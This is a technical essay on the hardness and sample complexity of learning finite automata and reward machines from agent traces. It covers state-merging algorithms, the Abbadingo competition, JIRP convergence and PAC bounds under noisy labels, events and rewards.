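The alphabet in Zhang's proof grows with the graph, so the proof doesn't show whether the problem is easier with a small alphabet. Dumitru and colleagues show that the problem is hard even with a binary alphabet. They replace each two-symbol trace, such as A ab, with a binary code for the vertex, a long run of L zeros and a binary code for the edge. The DFA must accept at the last zero of the run and reject at all the earlier ones, so it has to count the zeros, which takes a separate state for each. Vertices of the same colour can share one chain of counting states,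 but the two endpoints of an edge need separate chains.

Because the run is long, these chains make up most of the automaton. For the four-vertex graph, L = 33 is enough, and the sample consists of eight traces of 37 symbols with a label for every prefix. A consistent DFA with fewer than 33(K + 1) states exists exactly when K colours are enough, so the limit for three colours is 132 states. The size of the automaton is nearly proportional to the number of colours, so a good approximation to the smallest DFA would give a good approximation to the smallest number of colours. Finding such an approximation is also NP-hard. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA whose size is within a fixed polynomial in opt, even when every prefix is labelled. The same holds for Mealy machines.

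Finding a small consistent automaton can be hard even for a single episode. Dumitru and colleagues join all the traces into one string, with an even longer run of zeros before each trace. In a small enough automaton, that run always has to end in the same state, which acts as a reset. For the example graph, the string has 1,360 symbols, and some DFA with at most 265 states is consistent with it exactly when three colours are enough to colour the graph. Finding the smallest automaton for such strings is NP-complete.

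But the single string doesn't make approximation hard, because a DFA less than twice the smallest size always exists for it, no matter how many colours the graph needs. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest automaton from one fully labelled run.

*Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) gives the learner even more information. For each prefix of an accepted trace, the learner is told whether the prefix is accepted and which next symbols can still lead to acceptance. In the coffee task, the labels for the successful episode co would show that, after c, another c or an o can still lead to acceptance but d can't. This would rule out the three-state rival, which ignores broken vases, without the agent ever breaking one.

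The problem stays hard in general. Bhattamishra and colleagues take a hard DFA for traces of N binary symbols and add one more symbol at the end. The new automaton accepts if the last symbol is 1 or if the original DFA accepts the first N symbols. Before N symbols have been read, either next symbol can still lead to acceptance, so the labels are the same for every trace. The only informative label comes after N symbols and shows whether a final 0 would lead to acceptance. Predicting that label is the same as predicting the original DFA, which the cryptographic result rules out for any form of hypothesis. The same three authors had argued in a 2023 workshop paper that learning in this setting was possible in polynomial time, but they now call that claim incorrect.

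The search is also hard when the sample contains only accepted traces. A one-state automaton that accepts everything is always consistent with such a sample, so the learner needs another criterion. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) studies the problem of finding a DFA of a given size that accepts all the examples and as few other traces of up to a given length as possible. Bordais and Neider prove that computing the minimum number of accepted traces is NP-complete.

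### Small tasks and typical tasks

These theorems describe how computing time grows as automata and samples get larger, so they don't rule out solving a small task quickly. There are about 268 million four-state DFAs over three events, and a program that tests a million per second can test them all in four and a half minutes. For any fixed number of states and events, the number of automata is fixed, so the search time grows only in proportion to the length of the sample.

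The number of states and the number of events both have to be small for the search to be feasible. Pitt and Warmuth report a proof by Angluin that deciding whether even a two-state DFA fits the data is NP-hard. The difficulty must come from large alphabets, since there are only 2^(2k+2) two-state DFAs over k events. That is 256 automata for three events, but 2^514 for the 256 events that eight propositions can form.

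NP-hardness also means only that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on *some* samples (assuming P ≠ NP). The samples in these proofs encode graphs and logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect an agent walking around an office to produce similar ones. Pirnay and colleagues make the same point about the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities.

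The cryptographic result is stronger in this respect, because it rules out success on random samples from a specific distribution. But that distribution consists of encrypted messages, and the target automaton has a private key built into its transition table. Learning this automaton would mean learning to decrypt messages without the key, a task few designers would want to reward an agent for.

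## Learners that do find small automata, and the conditions they need

Despite the hardness results, a learner can search for the smallest automaton if a long running time on some samples is acceptable. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, can assign each node of the sample's prefix tree to one of s states. No state may contain both an accepted and a rejected trace, and nodes in the same state must lead to the same state on the same symbol. The search starts with a small s and raises it until an assignment exists. The result has exactly opt states, so the sample sizes calculated earlier apply (449 episodes for the coffee task with ε = δ = 5%). The search takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Limits of Exact Algorithms For Inference of Minimum Size Finite State Machines*, from the 1990s, Oliveira and Edwards gave two such programs an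 hour per problem and found that random machines became very difficult to infer at 13 to 15 states. Recent tools such as *DFAMiner* (2024) also look for a minimal automaton.

### State merging

Most fast methods start from the prefix tree and shrink it by merging states. *FlexFringe* (2022), a paper on a tool for modelling software from its traces, describes this as an effective heuristic despite the hardness results. Oncina and García published a standard version, RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), in 1992.

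In the six coffee episodes discussed earlier, co and oco are accepted and c, o, oo and dc are rejected. Without its dead state, the prefix tree has six states: the start, c, o, co, oc and oco. RPNI tries merging pairs of states, starting with the shortest prefixes, and keeps a merge if the resulting automaton still rejects all the rejected traces.

RPNI first tries to merge the start state with state c. The merged state has two transitions on o, one to state o and one to state co. A DFA can have only one transition per symbol from each state, so o and co must merge too. The new state is accepting because co is, so the automaton now accepts the trace o. That trace is labeled "reject" in the sample, so RPNI undoes the merge.

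Next it tries to merge the start with o:

1. The transition on o from the start now leads back to the start.
2. The symbol c leads from the start to both c and oc, so these two states merge.
3. From there, o leads to both co and oco, so these merge too.

| State | Merged prefixes | on c | on o | on d | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | start, o | s1 | s0 | – | no |
| s1 | c, oc | – | s2 | – | no |
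| s2 | co, oco | – | – | – | yes |

This automaton rejects all four rejected traces, so RPNI keeps it. Every further merge fails, so RPNI finishes with three states, down from six, after one successful merge.

The dashes are transitions that no accepted episode uses. RPNI sends them to a dead state, so its automaton rejects every trace with a broken vase but also rejects cco, a valid delivery. Making every dash a loop back to the same state would instead produce the three-state rival that ignores broken vases. Both automata fit all six episodes.

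RPNI's output is always consistent with the traces. According to Parekh and Honavar, its running time is at most proportional to the total length of all the traces times the square of the total length of the accepted ones. But its output has no general size limit of the kind the Occam theorem needs, and the hardness results make such a limit very unlikely for any fast algorithm that outputs DFAs.

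The theorem still applies after learning to whatever consistent automaton the learner returns, because the description-length version covers all of them at once. Suppose RPNI returns a 12-state automaton over three events after 5,000 episodes. The plain code from earlier describes it in 168 bits, so with δ = 5% its error is at most 2.4%. If RPNI returns 200 states instead, the description takes 5,200 bits and the bound is 72%, which is useless.

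RPNI returns the target automaton if the sample includes a *characteristic sample*. Roughly, every transition that can still lead to acceptance must appear in an accepted trace, and the sample must contain traces that distinguish the target's states. For the coffee task, ten traces are enough: co, cco, coc, coo and oco, all accepted, and the empty trace, c, o, cc and oo, all rejected. RPNI turns these into the correct four-state automaton, and adding more correctly labelled episodes doesn't change the result. None of the ten traces contains a broken vase, so RPNI handles vases correctly only because it rejects any trace containing a symbol that appears in no accepted trace.

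### From complete samples to sparse ones

Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's polynomial-time algorithm also merges states. It works on complete samples, which contain every trace up to some length, and finds the smallest consistent automaton, so its output meets the size condition. But complete samples are usually enormous. Traces up to length 2n − 2 are enough to identify an n-state target, which means 1,093 traces for the coffee task and about 4.8 trillion for a task with ten states and five events. An agent would also have to produce every trace, including any that are impossible in the building.

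Lang (1992), in *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, ran the algorithm on samples with most of the traces missing. When both the target and the sample were random, it often found an approximately correct automaton. Parekh and Honavar add that it could not recover the exact target from such samples, even in the average case.

### The Abbadingo competition

Lang and Barak Pearlmutter then organised a public competition, Abbadingo One, to find algorithms that could handle larger targets and sparser data. According to *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998), the targets were random DFAs over two symbols, with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states. Participants received random labelled strings and had to predict the labels of 1,800 new ones. A server reported only whether at least 99% of their answers were correct,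 so they couldn't use their scores to improve their programs.

The table gives the number of training strings for each problem. The last column gives the number of strings that the Occam theorem requires for an error of 1% with δ = 5%, if the learner returns an automaton with no more states than the target. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm could already solve the practice problems.

| States | Practice | Dense | Medium | Sparse | Occam theorem |
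|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,456 | 3,478 | 2,499 | 1,521 | about 38,000 |
| 128 | 13,894 | 10,723 | 7,553 | 4,382 (unsolved) | about 84,000 |
| 256 | 36,992 | 28,413 | 19,834 | 11,255 (unsolved) | about 186,000 |
| 512 | 115,000 | 87,500 | 60,000 | 32,500 (unsolved) | about 407,000 |

Participants solved nine of the twelve official problems. Hugues Juillé solved the first four with a beam search, which was too slow for the larger targets. Rodney Price then solved the largest ones with a new method, *evidence-driven state merging* (EDSM).

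When data are sparse, the sample often has no labels that would expose a wrong merge, and each wrong merge leads to others. Price's program therefore makes the best-tested merges first. A merge scores one point each time the program checks a label against another and the two agree, and a single conflict rules the merge out.

For the coffee sample, EDSM builds its tree from both accepted and rejected traces. Merging the start with o scores 2, because o and oo are both rejected and co and oco are both accepted. Merging the start with d scores 1, because c and dc are both rejected. A faster version by Juillé, which builds the automaton outwards from the start, makes only these two merges. The merge with d is a mistake, because the automaton then stays in its start state when the vase is broken at the start. A seventh episode, dco labelled "reject", would have prevented this merge.

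Price estimated that if each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, ten comparisons per merge give 93% confidence that every merge for a 64-state target is right. The best opening merges scored 19 on the dense 64-state problem, 13 on the medium one and only 5 on the sparse one. Price's method failed on the sparse problem, which Juillé later solved by also searching alternatives for the first few merges.

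After the competition, Lang and Pearlmutter tested EDSM on 100 new random problems of each type. With 64 states and 2,499 strings, its median error was 0.4%, compared with 42% for the Trakhtenbrot-Barzdin algorithm. With this much data, the Occam theorem guarantees only an error of at most 15% for a consistent automaton with up to 64 states. Random targets and random strings are much easier than the worst case that the theorem covers.

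With 1,521 strings, the median error was about 48%, hardly better than guessing. The theorem implies that a consistent automaton with up to 64 states would very probably have had an error below 26%, so EDSM must often have returned a larger one. A user who knew the target's approximate size could have noticed this without any test strings.

Size was also useful for choosing between two learned automata. In another experiment, on 1,000 random problems with about 64 states and 2,000 strings each, one version of EDSM solved 379 and a faster version solved 311. Running both and keeping the smaller automaton solved 423.

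Merging algorithms did less well on a more recent benchmark. Soubki and Heinz (2023) tested RPNI, EDSM and a third merging algorithm, ALERGIA, on MLRegTest, a collection of regular languages. The three did worse than neural networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters. This didn't surprise Soubki and Heinz much, because the merging algorithms are so much simpler, but theoretical results for RPNI and ALERGIA had suggested that these two would do better. RPNI's guarantee holds only if the training set contains a characteristic sample, and a benchmark's training set may not contain one.

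### Typical automata and random walks

No theorem fully explains why random automata are so easy to learn in these experiments. Kontorovich announced a proof in *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (2009) but withdrew the paper after Dana Angluin and Lev Reyzin found an error. Proving that random DFAs are hard to PAC-learn is also an open problem, according to *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025). *Learning a Random DFA from Uniform Strings and State Information*, by Angluin and Chen, gives an efficient algorithm, but the learner also receives information about the state each string reaches.

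Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, proved that learning is possible when only part of the automaton is random. They make four assumptions:

- An adversary may choose the transition table.
- A fair coin then decides whether each state accepts or rejects.
- Every symbol in a trace is random.
- The learner sees the label of every state it passes through.

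The learner identifies each state by its *signature*, the labels of all the states reachable from it within d steps. If the automaton has n states and d is at least 2 log₂(n²/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the coin tosses give different signatures to all states that behave differently. The learner fills in signatures as it observes more traces, and merges states when their signatures match.

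This method does meet the size condition. At most n states ever have complete signatures, and each adds at most two unfinished successors, so the output has at most 2n + 1 states. The number of episodes is polynomial but large. The learner has to report that it can't predict the next label on the order of (n⁵/δ²) log(n/δ) times, which is about 200 million for ten states and δ = 5%, ignoring constant factors.

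The coins may be biased, as long as each state has some minimum chance of getting either label. But a designer chooses deliberately what to reward. In the coffee task, three of the four states reject, and in a longer task an agent may pass through dozens of states before it gets any reward. States far from the reward could then have the same signature even though they represent different stages of the task. A learning agent also doesn't choose its steps at random.

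### Tasks in which order doesn't matter

An automaton is *commutative* if its label for a trace depends only on how many times each event occurs. "Pick up two coffees and never break a vase" is a commutative task, unlike the original coffee task.

For commutative targets with s states and k events, Abe showed in *Learning Commutative Deterministic Finite State Automata in Polynomial Time* (1990) that a polynomial-time learner needs on the order of

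(1/ε) (log(1/δ) + s^(2k) · k log s)

examples, for any distribution and traces of any length. This is polynomial in s only if k is fixed. With four states, three events and ε = 5%, the formula gives several hundred thousand examples, ignoring constant factors, whereas a learner that searched all four-state DFAs would need 449. Abe's learner uses far more data in exchange for a fast algorithm.

This learner's hypotheses aren't DFAs, so the size condition for DFAs doesn't apply. Its guarantee comes from a limit on the total number of mistakes it can make while predicting labels one at a time. A general result by Nick Littlestone converts that limit into a PAC bound. Pitt and Warmuth's hardness theorem doesn't cover learners like this one.

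### Simple examples

Parekh and Honavar don't restrict the target, but they assume that each trace x has probability roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given the target. Traces that a short program can compute from the target are therefore common.

A characteristic sample consists of such traces. For a target with N states, a program can list a characteristic sample of about N² traces, each shorter than 2N symbols. Given the target, the program can output any one of these traces from its position in the list, which takes on the order of log N bits to specify. Each trace therefore has a probability of at least one divided by a polynomial in N, and a sample of polynomial size will very probably contain them all. RPNI then returns the smallest automaton equivalent to the target, so the size condition holds too.

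This distribution depends on the target automaton, as if a helpful teacher who knows the answer had chosen the examples. It even makes a description of the target a likely example, so a learner could search the sample for descriptions of automata and return one that fits. Parekh and Honavar acknowledge this loophole and point out that RPNI doesn't use it. A further result uses a distribution that doesn't depend on the target, but it covers only automata with very short descriptions, on the order of log N bits.

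An agent's episodes depend on the floor plan and its policy, and neither necessarily favours traces that are informative about the reward. The ten traces for the coffee task are all short, so a wandering agent might well produce them. In a task with a long sequence of steps, it may rarely or never reach the later steps.

### Merging for reward machines

Merging also works for reward machines if the program compares rewards instead of accept-or-reject labels. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) adapts RPNI in this way for agents that see only part of their environment.

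In one of their examples, an agent in a corridor can enter a locked room only if it has already picked up a key, and entering the room earns a reward. The agent sees only that it is in the corridor. Moving up from there only sometimes earns a reward, so a reward machine would need extra states to track whether the agent has the key, even though the key affects only where the agent can go.

Wu and colleagues therefore learn two machines, a *transition machine* and a reward machine. The transition machine predicts what the agent will see next, and its state keeps track of the key. The program adds this state to each recorded observation and infers the reward machine from the result. Before merging, it removes events that the designer knows have no effect and observation-action pairs whose outcome never varies.

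The method returns the smallest correct machines if the sample covers every state and transition and contains enough evidence to tell apart any two histories that lead to different states. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Without it, the output has no size guarantee, and the running time is at most proportional to the cube of the number of states in the prefix tree.

In the experiments, an agent that moved at random collected all the traces. Wu and colleagues compared their method with one based on hidden Markov models, which learns a DFA, and one based on integer linear programming, which learns a reward machine:

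| Grid | Traces | Average steps | Merging | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 275 | 26.7 | 1.3 s | 104 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 500 | 124.4 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5 | 6,000 | 257.6 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

Another test used a 25 × 25 grid generated from a random transition machine with seven states and a random reward machine with three. Given 1,000 traces, the program returned a seven-state transition machine and a two-state reward machine in about seven minutes. With 10,000 traces, it returned machines of the same sizes and took about ten times as long, far less than the cubic worst case. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that used the two machines as memory then found the optimal policy.

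When Wu and colleagues left out the transition machine's state, merging the same 1,000 traces produced a much larger reward machine, with 218 states. Even without its rewards, describing that machine in the plain code takes more than 8,000 bits, or over eight per episode, so the Occam bound gives no guarantee. With 10,000 traces, the number of states fell to 15.

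## When the sample comes from an agent's own experience

The sample sizes so far assume independent episodes with correct labels. In reinforcement learning, the agent collects the episodes itself, often with a policy that changes as it learns, and sensors may record events and rewards incorrectly. Some of these complications only raise the number of episodes needed, but others make the formula inapplicable.

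### One episode is one example

An agent that acts for 100 steps receives 100 rewards, but the whole episode counts as a single example in the theorem. The trace is the input and the sequence of rewards is its label, so a reward machine gets the example wrong if it gets any of the 100 rewards wrong. The proof still works because it doesn't require the labels to be "accept" or "reject". A machine with an error above ε reproduces the rewards of a new episode with probability less than 1 − ε. If the episodes are independent, it fits all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and the union bound completes the proof as before.

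Treating each reward as an example would give a false guarantee. Learning a four-state reward machine over three events with two possible rewards takes 559 episodes for ε = δ = 5%, but six episodes of 100 steps each would seem to be enough because they contain 600 rewards. Suppose a machine ignores broken vases, which makes it wrong in 5% of episodes. It fits all six episodes with probability 0.95^6, or 74%. If the 600 rewards were independent tests, each with a 5% chance of exposing the mistake, the probability would be about 4 in 100 trillion.

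The rewards within an episode aren't independent because they share one history. If no vase breaks, none of the 100 rewards can be used to check what the machine does after a breakage. In a driving task that Xu and colleagues use, the car can earn a reward only at the end, after about 100 time units, if it arrives without violating the right-of-way rules. All earlier rewards are 0 whether or not the car obeys the rules.

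### Fixed and changing policies

In a simulator, the designer can easily make episodes independent by fixing the behaviour policy and resetting the environment before each one. The policy can still be random, and the agent can still slip, as it does in the office experiments of Xu and colleagues. The floor plan, the slips and the policy together determine the distribution D, and each episode is a fresh draw from it. The reset has to restore everything that affects later events or rewards. If it doesn't replace a broken vase, for example, later episodes follow a different distribution from earlier ones.

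A policy that learns between episodes breaks the assumption, because what happened in one episode affects how the agent behaves in the next. Part of the proof survives if the learner keeps every episode. Take one automaton, fixed in advance. Given everything that happened earlier, it fits the next episode with probability 1 minus its error under the policy now in use. These conditional probabilities still multiply. The union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every automaton in H that fits all m episodes has an *average* error of at most

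(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where the error for each episode is calculated under the policy that produced it. With 559 episodes, the limit on the average is 5% for the four-state reward machine. This average could conceal an error of nearly 10% in the second half of training if the error was zero in the first half. It also implies nothing about the policy that the agent will follow next.

### Learners that keep only counterexamples

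Many reward-machine learners don't keep every episode. JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, runs an episode and compares the rewards with those its current hypothesis predicts. If they differ, JIRP adds the episode to its sample as a *counterexample* and searches for a smallest machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far.

In the coffee task, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for a delivery with nothing broken. The learner could start with a one-state hypothesis that always outputs a reward of 0. Wherever the counterexamples don't determine a transition, the learner would make it a loop with reward 0.

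| New counterexample | True rewards | Smallest machine consistent with the counterexamples so far |
|---|---|---|
| co | 0, 1 | one state; every o pays 1 |
| o | 0 | two states; o pays 1 only after a c |
| dco | 0, 0, 0 | two states; a second c cancels the first, and a d at the start counts as picking up coffee |

The last hypothesis is wrong about cco, a delivery in which the agent visits the coffee machine twice. The previous hypothesis was right about cco, so if the agent produced that episode while that hypothesis was in use, JIRP did not add it to the sample. The last hypothesis can therefore fit all three counterexamples and still contradict an episode the agent has already experienced.

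The sample-size formula doesn't apply to JIRP because the counterexamples are not draws from D. Each one is in the sample only because an earlier hypothesis got it wrong. Counting all of the agent's episodes doesn't help either, because the current machine need not be consistent with the episodes that JIRP left out of the sample.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless prove that JIRP eventually finds a machine that correctly predicts every reward the agent can receive. Their argument runs as follows:

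1. The true machine is consistent with every counterexample. JIRP always picks a smallest consistent machine, so no hypothesis has more states than the true machine.
2. JIRP never returns to a hypothesis that it has abandoned. The counterexample that refuted the hypothesis stays in the sample, and every later hypothesis has to fit it.
3. There are only finitely many machines up to the size of the true one, so from some point on the hypothesis stops changing.
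4. Suppose this final hypothesis were wrong about some trace that the agent can produce. It would then also be wrong about a trace short enough to fit into one episode. The agent always takes random actions with some small probability, so it will almost surely produce that trace at some point. The hypothesis would then have to change, which contradicts step 3.

Step 3 requires a finite set of possible rewards. The paper's definition allows any real number, but a finite machine outputs only finitely many different rewards. The hypotheses therefore need only use rewards that the agent has already received.

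Step 4 requires long episodes. If the environment has M states and the true machine has A, Xu and colleagues ask for at least 2^(M+1) · (A + 1) − 1 steps, which is about 3 × 10^33 for the office's 108 cells and a four-state machine. But episodes of 1,728 steps are enough. At each step, the agent's cell and the current states of the two machines form a triple. There are at most M · A² = 1,728 triples, and the shortest path to a disagreement never visits the same one twice. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 steps in the office.

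The guarantee covers only sequences of events that the agent can produce. In the driving task, JIRP returned a reward machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on all such sequences. Parac and colleagues, in their work on noisy environments, describe an office that the agent can reach only after visiting the coffee machine. A smallest consistent reward machine then rewards reaching the office and omits the coffee step. It predicts every reward in that building but isn't the reward machine the designer intended.

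The proof also gives no rate of convergence. If the agent has four actions and takes a random one 10% of the time, the proof guarantees each action a probability of only 2.5%. A specific detour of ten moves could therefore have a probability as low as 10^(−16) per episode, and the machine might stay wrong until the agent took that detour.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the exact search with a version of RPNI, the state-merging algorithm. This loses the convergence guarantee, because the output may not be a smallest machine. The agent still reached an optimal policy within 150,000 training steps in the office. A hierarchical method and ordinary Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred each got only 60% of the best average reward within 200,000 steps.

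### Testing each hypothesis on fresh episodes

For ε = δ = 5%, the test-set bound gives a learner like JIRP a PAC guarantee if its hypothesis is right on 60 fresh episodes. But a bad hypothesis can pass this test almost 5% of the time, so if the learner tests 20 bad hypotheses in a row, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 61%.

Dana Angluin's solution is to make each test longer than the last. The i-th hypothesis must be right on

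(1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

fresh episodes, rounded up. A hypothesis with an error above ε passes this test with probability at most δ · 2^(−i). These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many hypotheses the learner tries. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never accepts a bad one.

Angluin's schedule replaces *equivalence queries*, in which a learner asks a teacher whether its automaton is correct. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) states the schedule and its PAC guarantee, and *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) gives the same formula for automata. With ε = δ = 5%, the first test takes 74 episodes and the tenth takes 199. All ten tests take at most 1,366 episodes, and fewer if the bad hypotheses fail early.

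These numbers don't depend on the size of the machine or on how the learner found it, so the test works as well for RPNI's output. The test episodes must come from a fixed policy with resets, and the guarantee holds only for that policy. After a failed test, the learner can add those episodes to its sample, but the next test needs new ones.

### One long run without resets

A robot in a real building may have no way to reset, so its data consist of one long run. If the behaviour policy depends only on the robot's position, the positions form a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Positions recorded far enough apart in time are then almost independent. According to *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017), the gap needed is about the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting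 point no longer matters. *MCMC Learning* (2013) points out that a learner can use a rapidly mixing chain to approximately simulate independent examples.

Suppose the mixing time is 200 steps. The learner could use 559 stretches of 50 steps each and skip 3,200 steps, or 16 mixing times, before each stretch. By the standard properties of mixing times, each starting point then differs from an independent one with probability at most 2^(−16). Over all 559 stretches, this adds less than 0.01 to δ. The run would take about 1.8 million steps, while 559 episodes of 50 steps with resets would take about 28,000.

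The mixing time is usually unknown. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) shows how to estimate it from the data, so the designer can calculate a guarantee that depends on it.

History-dependent rewards add a difficulty that waiting may not remove. If one stretch begins with the agent already carrying coffee and another begins without it, the same events earn different rewards, so the rewards are no longer a function of the recorded trace. Once the agent breaks a vase, the four-state automaton stays in its rejecting state q3 and the rest of the run earns nothing, so the learner needs the task itself to be reset.

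### When no automaton fits the labels

If a supervisor mislabels some episodes, or the designer allows too few states, H may contain no automaton that fits the whole sample. Langford's square-root bound covers such cases, and a similar argument gives a sample size for a learner that returns an automaton with the fewest mistakes on the sample.

The argument replaces the survival probability with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses for the same purpose. For one automaton fixed in advance, the probability that its error rate on m independent episodes differs from its true error rate by ξ or more is at most 2e^(−2mξ²). Setting ξ = ε/2 and applying the union bound gives

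m ≥ (2/ε²) (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)).

With this many episodes, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every automaton in H has an error rate on the sample within ε/2 of its true error rate. When this holds, an automaton that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample has a true error rate at most ε above the lowest in H.

For four-state DFAs over three events and ε = δ = 5%, this takes 18,478 episodes instead of 449, because the denominator contains ε² instead of ε. In the consistent case, a single mistake eliminates an automaton. Here the learner may have to distinguish an automaton that is wrong 20% of the time from one that is wrong 25% of the time, which takes many more episodes. *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives a lower bound that also grows with 1/ε² when the labels can be arbitrary, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

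Dana Angluin and Philip Laird found that random mistakes are much less harmful than this bound suggests. In their model, each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below 1/2. An automaton whose true error is e then disagrees with the recorded labels at the rate

η + (1 − 2η)e.

This rate increases with e, so noise doesn't change the expected ranking of the automata, and the target comes first with a rate of η. The gap between the target and an automaton with error ε shrinks from ε to (1 − 2η)ε. Substituting this gap for ε in the formula above gives

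m ≥ 2 (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²).

The four-state DFAs need 28,872 episodes if 10% of the labels are wrong and 51,327 if 20% are wrong. The guarantee still applies to the correct labels, so even with 20% of the training labels wrong, the chosen automaton has an error of at most 5% against the target. The designer needs an upper limit on η to calculate m, and Diochnos shows how to estimate one from a separate set of examples. *Noise in Classification* adds that, under random noise, a number of examples proportional to 1/ε is enough, so the formula above overestimates m for small ε.

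The mistakes have to be random. Suppose the supervisor overlooks a broken vase more than half the time but makes no other mistakes. Most deliveries with a breakage then carry the label "accept", so the three-state rival, which ignores broken vases, disagrees with the recorded labels less often than the correct four-state automaton does. With enough episodes, the learner will almost certainly choose the rival.

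### Noisy rewards

Rewards can also vary without any error. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task in which the agent picks up equipment, finds gold or platinum and takes it to the market. The payment fluctuates with the purity of the ore and the market price. The agent can therefore receive different rewards for the same trace, in which case no ordinary reward machine is consistent with the sample. Even if no trace repeats, a consistent machine may need a huge number of states to reproduce the fluctuations.

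Corazza and colleagues define a *stochastic reward machine*, in which each transition has a probability distribution over rewards. The learner is given a limit on the noise, and a machine counts as consistent if every recorded reward is within this limit of the mean reward for its transition. A constraint solver then finds a smallest machine that is consistent with the counterexamples in this looser sense.

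The looser test leaves the means uncertain. Suppose one event gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another gives rewards between 10 and 100. The noise limit has to be 45 to cover the second event, but then any mean from −44 to 45 fits every possible reward for the first event. The algorithm therefore also estimates each mean from the rewards.

Corazza and colleagues prove that their method converges to a machine with the correct means, which is enough to find the optimal policy. Their proof assumes that noise never hides a difference between two means. A reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and another spread evenly between 0 and 1 would violate this assumption. Their means are 0.15 and 0.5, but with a noise limit of 0.5, all values of both rewards are consistent with a mean of 0.5. As with JIRP, the proof does not give the number of samples needed.

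Each algorithm ran ten times on the mining task and ten times on a crop-farming task. JIRP timed out on both because it kept inferring larger machines. A simpler method, which replays each counterexample and averages the rewards, converged more slowly on the mining task with 20 replays per counterexample. On the farming task, it got stuck trying to collect even five replays, because the same trajectory rarely occurs twice. All three methods did equally well when the rewards had no noise.

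### Noisy events

If a sensor misreports an event, the trace is wrong. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives a ten-cell example in which a faulty map shows several offices when there is only one. Traces with the same recorded events can then earn different rewards, so no reward machine over these events can express the task. The paper's algorithm estimates the probability that each cell contains coffee, an office or an obstacle. When these estimates have changed enough, it empties the sample and restarts JIRP. Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges in the limit if the estimated map is eventually more likely to be right than wrong.

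Parac and colleagues keep the uncertainty in the data instead. Even a very good sensor can leave a lot of it. In their example, 2 of the 108 cells have coffee, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. When it fires, the probability that the agent has really found coffee is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 65%,

because there are so many cells where it could give a false alarm.

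The Prob-IRM method turns each uncertain trace into ten possible traces by sampling events according to their probabilities. It then looks for a reward machine that minimises its description length plus a penalty for the traces it fails to explain. Like Sterkenburg's learner, it accepts some errors on the sample to get a simpler hypothesis.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM in the office world with sensors whose detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Only the sensors for the first required event were noisy. At every noise level, Prob-IRM solved both the coffee task and a harder version that also required collecting the mail. An earlier method that assumes perfect sensors did well without noise but much worse with it.

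With 80% sensors, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four and failed badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without any sensor error falls exponentially with the length of the task. For four locations, the search for a machine took on average 0.2% of the total running time with perfect sensors and 27% with 80% sensors.

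Tolerating errors also undermines JIRP's convergence argument, because a new hypothesis no longer has to fit every old counterexample. Parac and colleagues describe a task in which the agent should visit either A or B. If the penalty for adding an edge to the machine is larger than the penalty for leaving some traces unexplained, the learner can alternate forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. They consider this unlikely in practice, since each switch takes more episodes than the last, and the hundredth would take about 500 million.

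Hoeffding's bound still applies when events are noisy, because it requires only that the recorded episodes are independent draws from one distribution. But it guarantees a machine that is nearly the best at predicting rewards from the *recorded* events, which may not be the machine for the intended task. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy, an agent with a learned machine did better at the coffee task than one with the correct, handwritten machine. False alarms from the coffee and office sensors could make the agent with the handwritten machine treat the task as finished, which ended the episode too early. The agent with the learned machine was slower to do so.

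### Rewards and events that leave out the vases

If the labels ignore broken vases, the target becomes the three-state automaton. Suppose the label comes from a button that the person in the office presses when the coffee arrives. An episode such as dco is then labeled "accept", which rules out the four-state automaton for the intended task.

The guarantees still hold. For an automaton with at most four states, 449 episodes are still enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. But the error now measures disagreement with the button. Angluin's fresh tests don't reveal this problem either, because they use the same button.

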